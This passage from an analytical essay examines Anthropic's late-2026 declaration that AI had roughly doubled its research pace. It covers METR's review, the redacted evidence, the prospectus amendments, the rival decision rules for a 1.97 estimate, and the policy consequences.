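Outsiders could not have done this calculation. Mowshowitz points out that the models Anthropic had released were consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace, and that only the unreleased models made that reading hard to sustain. The speed-up estimates in Anthropic's system cards had risen from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card, in late September, to about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

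METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed with each other. One told METR that AI had led people to try many more ideas, because they used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

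AI's share of the increase matters because a stricter threshold could require AI alone to double the rate of progress. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old rate. At that share, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate before AI alone had doubled it. By Cotra's account, the July wording requires only that the doubling be plausibly due to AI, so it doesn't seem to require subtracting the part due to other causes.

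Staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra notes that this is close to her tenfold estimate, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because her estimate could easily have been five or fifteen, and the poll answers were rough impressions.

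### What the public could not see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose where material was redacted and whether a conclusion depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

This was better than the arrangement in the spring, when Anthropic had a general power to veto METR's review, though it did not use the veto or redact anything. In November METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

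The company's reason is plausible, because a description of how AI speeds up research would help rivals do the same, and that could bring the danger closer. But the reason applies better to methods than to results. If the company had stated in August that its best estimate was 1.97, rivals would have learned very little about how to reach that figure.

Cotra based her view that Anthropic had reached the threshold on METR's public report and the company's policy. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her judgement is the clearest from outside the company, but it depends on a conclusion whose main evidence she couldn't check either.

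### Four statements in sixteen days

While METR was finishing its report, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that helps to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

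Anthropic amended its preliminary prospectus on 2 November. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the amended filing had new text on AI safety. As Cotra quotes the filing, the company now told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. On 10 November, a further amendment to the prospectus declared that Anthropic had met it, based on the progress the company expected rather than a doubling it had observed.

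| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 February | Determination for Claude Opus 4.6 | Not met (under the older AI R&D-4 wording) |
| 14 August | Risk report, on models up to 15 July | Not met; "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Share prospectus | Presents AI that builds better AI as central to the business, in Mowshowitz's reading |
| 2 November | First amendment | "May imminently meet" it |
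| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Plausibly crossed by the July models |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | Not met by this model, with uncertainty |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Met, on expectation |

Anthropic's last two statements don't necessarily contradict each other. A system card assesses one model, while the pace of progress depends on the whole company, including its unreleased models and the people who use them. But someone who read only the system card would have reached the opposite conclusion from someone who read only the prospectus, even though Anthropic issued both in the same week.

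Oddly, the declaration came in a share prospectus and not in a risk report. Investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in a registration statement, so a company has a strong reason to disclose early anything that might affect its business. They can't sue in the same way over a safety document that describes 1.97 as less than two. Anthropic may therefore have disclosed the estimate more because of securities law than because of its own policy, though only Anthropic knows why it chose that moment.

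The prospectus also gave the company an incentive to declare the threshold early. If AI that improves AI is the business plan, telling investors that progress has doubled is partly a warning and partly good news about the product. This incentive is much safer than one to declare it late, but it is another reason to want to see the evidence.

### One record, several answers

Observing a single model gave the result "not met" on 9 November, and calculating an estimate for the whole company gave "met" the next day. The result of a fixed formula would have depended on details the policy doesn't specify. The table shows the results of applying four possible rules to the published figures.

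| Rule for declaring a doubling | Figure used | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's indicator is at least 2 | 1.97 | Not met |
| METR's best estimate is at least 2 | 1.9 | Not met |
| The whole 95% interval is at or above 2 | 1.5 to 2.8 | Not met |
| The 95% interval doesn't rule out 2 | 1.5 to 2.8 | Met |

Anthropic was below the threshold in November by any rule based on a best estimate. Under the fourth rule, it would have had to apply precautions, much as it did for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 when it could not rule out a danger. The fourth rule is awkward because a worse measurement widens the interval and makes a company reach the threshold sooner, but this also gives the company good reason to measure carefully.

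The interval also implies a roughly 40% chance that the true figure was 2 or more, if 1.9 is the middle of the likely range and 2.8 is near the top. By the cut-off for precaution given earlier, a company should act at 40% even if a miss is only one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. The 40% is doubtful because the assumptions are uncertain, but it would have to be wrong by a lot to change that decision.

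None of this depends much on whether the number is 1.97 or 2.03. Setting the threshold at exactly two is a convention, like starting the day at midnight. A company very near the threshold should say so, whether it is above or below.

### The case for declaring on expectation

Researchers can detect a doubling in the pace of progress only after enough models have come out at the new pace, so the measurement comes late. The average over the past year may also be well below the pace at the end of it. If progress sped up steadily from the old rate over the twelve months to October 2026, an average of 1.9 times that rate would mean that the company finished the year at 2.8 times. If progress sped up all at once in late 2025 and then held steady, the company was still at 1.9 times. If there was only a single jump in ability, the pace might already have fallen back. METR thought the newer unreleased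 models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Given this and a best estimate of 1.9, "we expect to reach two" is a modest forecast.

Waiting for proof is a particular problem with this threshold, because the research gets faster and harder to check in the meantime. Some Muslim authorities announce the start of the month before the evening it begins so that people have time to prepare, and a company that has to build better monitoring also needs time.

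### The case against it

The public can detect those authorities' mistakes. When Muhammadiyah announces the start of Ramadan months ahead, anyone can repeat the calculation and then look at the sky. Anthropic, however, did not publish the forecasts behind its declaration. METR had access to forecasts for a future model's results, but as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would most need to judge whether progress will keep speeding up.

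A declaration without a number or a date is also hard to refute. If Anthropic's progress is 1.6 times the old rate next spring, the company could say that it still expects a doubling, or that its expectation was reasonable at the time. Verbiest's prediction was easier to test, because he had to tell the Chinese court where a shadow would end before anyone measured it.

The word "expect" also lets the company choose when to declare the threshold met. In August the private report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. Many people in that position would have expected to reach two fairly soon. Anthropic could have declared the threshold met then or waited until its best estimate passed two, and either choice would have fit the wording.

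The evidence also covers a narrower range of work than the threshold does. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and Lorica cautions that it isn't clear how far the findings apply to more complicated work. Research depends partly on deciding which experiment to run, and nobody knows the right choice in advance. A forecast based on tasks with clear answers could therefore overestimate progress on the tasks that matter most.

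On balance, declaring early was the better choice. If the forecast is wrong, the main harm is some unnecessary caution, as long as the duties are moderate. But Anthropic could have met most of the objections by publishing one sentence with the declaration, such as a forecast that its index would grow at 2.2 times the old rate over the following six months, with a range. A ratio like that wouldn't show rivals how to reproduce the work, and after six months anyone with the company's scores could have checked the forecast. METR could do this even if the scores stayed private.

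### What the declaration changed

Under the policy Anthropic replaced in February, if a model crossed AI R&D-4, the company would have had to write a full argument identifying the most immediate risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them. The upper threshold came with requirements that might have stopped development. The rewritten policy requires much less. According to METR, Anthropic accepted in its February risk report that its risk reports would have to be more comprehensive if it became less sure that its models couldn't automate research. It publishes these reports every three to six months, so the next should appear by about the middle of February 2027. That report will be the first chance to see whether the declaration has led to more comprehensive reporting.

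The policy's clauses on competitors, which can require Anthropic to delay, may not have applied. They concern a model past the threshold, and a declaration based on the whole company's expected pace does not show whether any particular model is past it. Google DeepMind had reported in October that AI was not significantly speeding up its own progress. That is some evidence that one competitor was behind, but the clause for a company that is ahead requires clear evidence about all competitors.

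Anthropic paused general releases on 30 November, twenty days after the declaration, though the policy did not require it to. Stopping public releases does little about automated research, because the models that speed up Anthropic's work are already in use inside the company, and Model 2 never had a public release to delay.

Anthropic's policy page, as updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as current, so the company had not changed the threshold's wording in the three weeks after declaring it met. That is better than its handling of Claude Opus 4.7, when it set aside a threshold's literal wording and then rewrote it. In August Mowshowitz had predicted that a leading company would change or ignore a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and would treat an obviously risky model as having crossed even if it was technically below. In November Anthropic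 did something close to the second, at least in what it declared.

This also gives some support to Holden Karnofsky's complaint that the old policy put him under pressure to find models below the upper thresholds. Once the consequence was mostly a longer report, Anthropic declared the threshold met while its best published estimate was still a little under two. The critics can point to the same fact, since a declaration that requires so little of the company also gives the public little protection. It is impossible to know whether Anthropic would have counted 1.97 as a doubling under the old policy, with its largest training runs at stake, but it seems unlikely.
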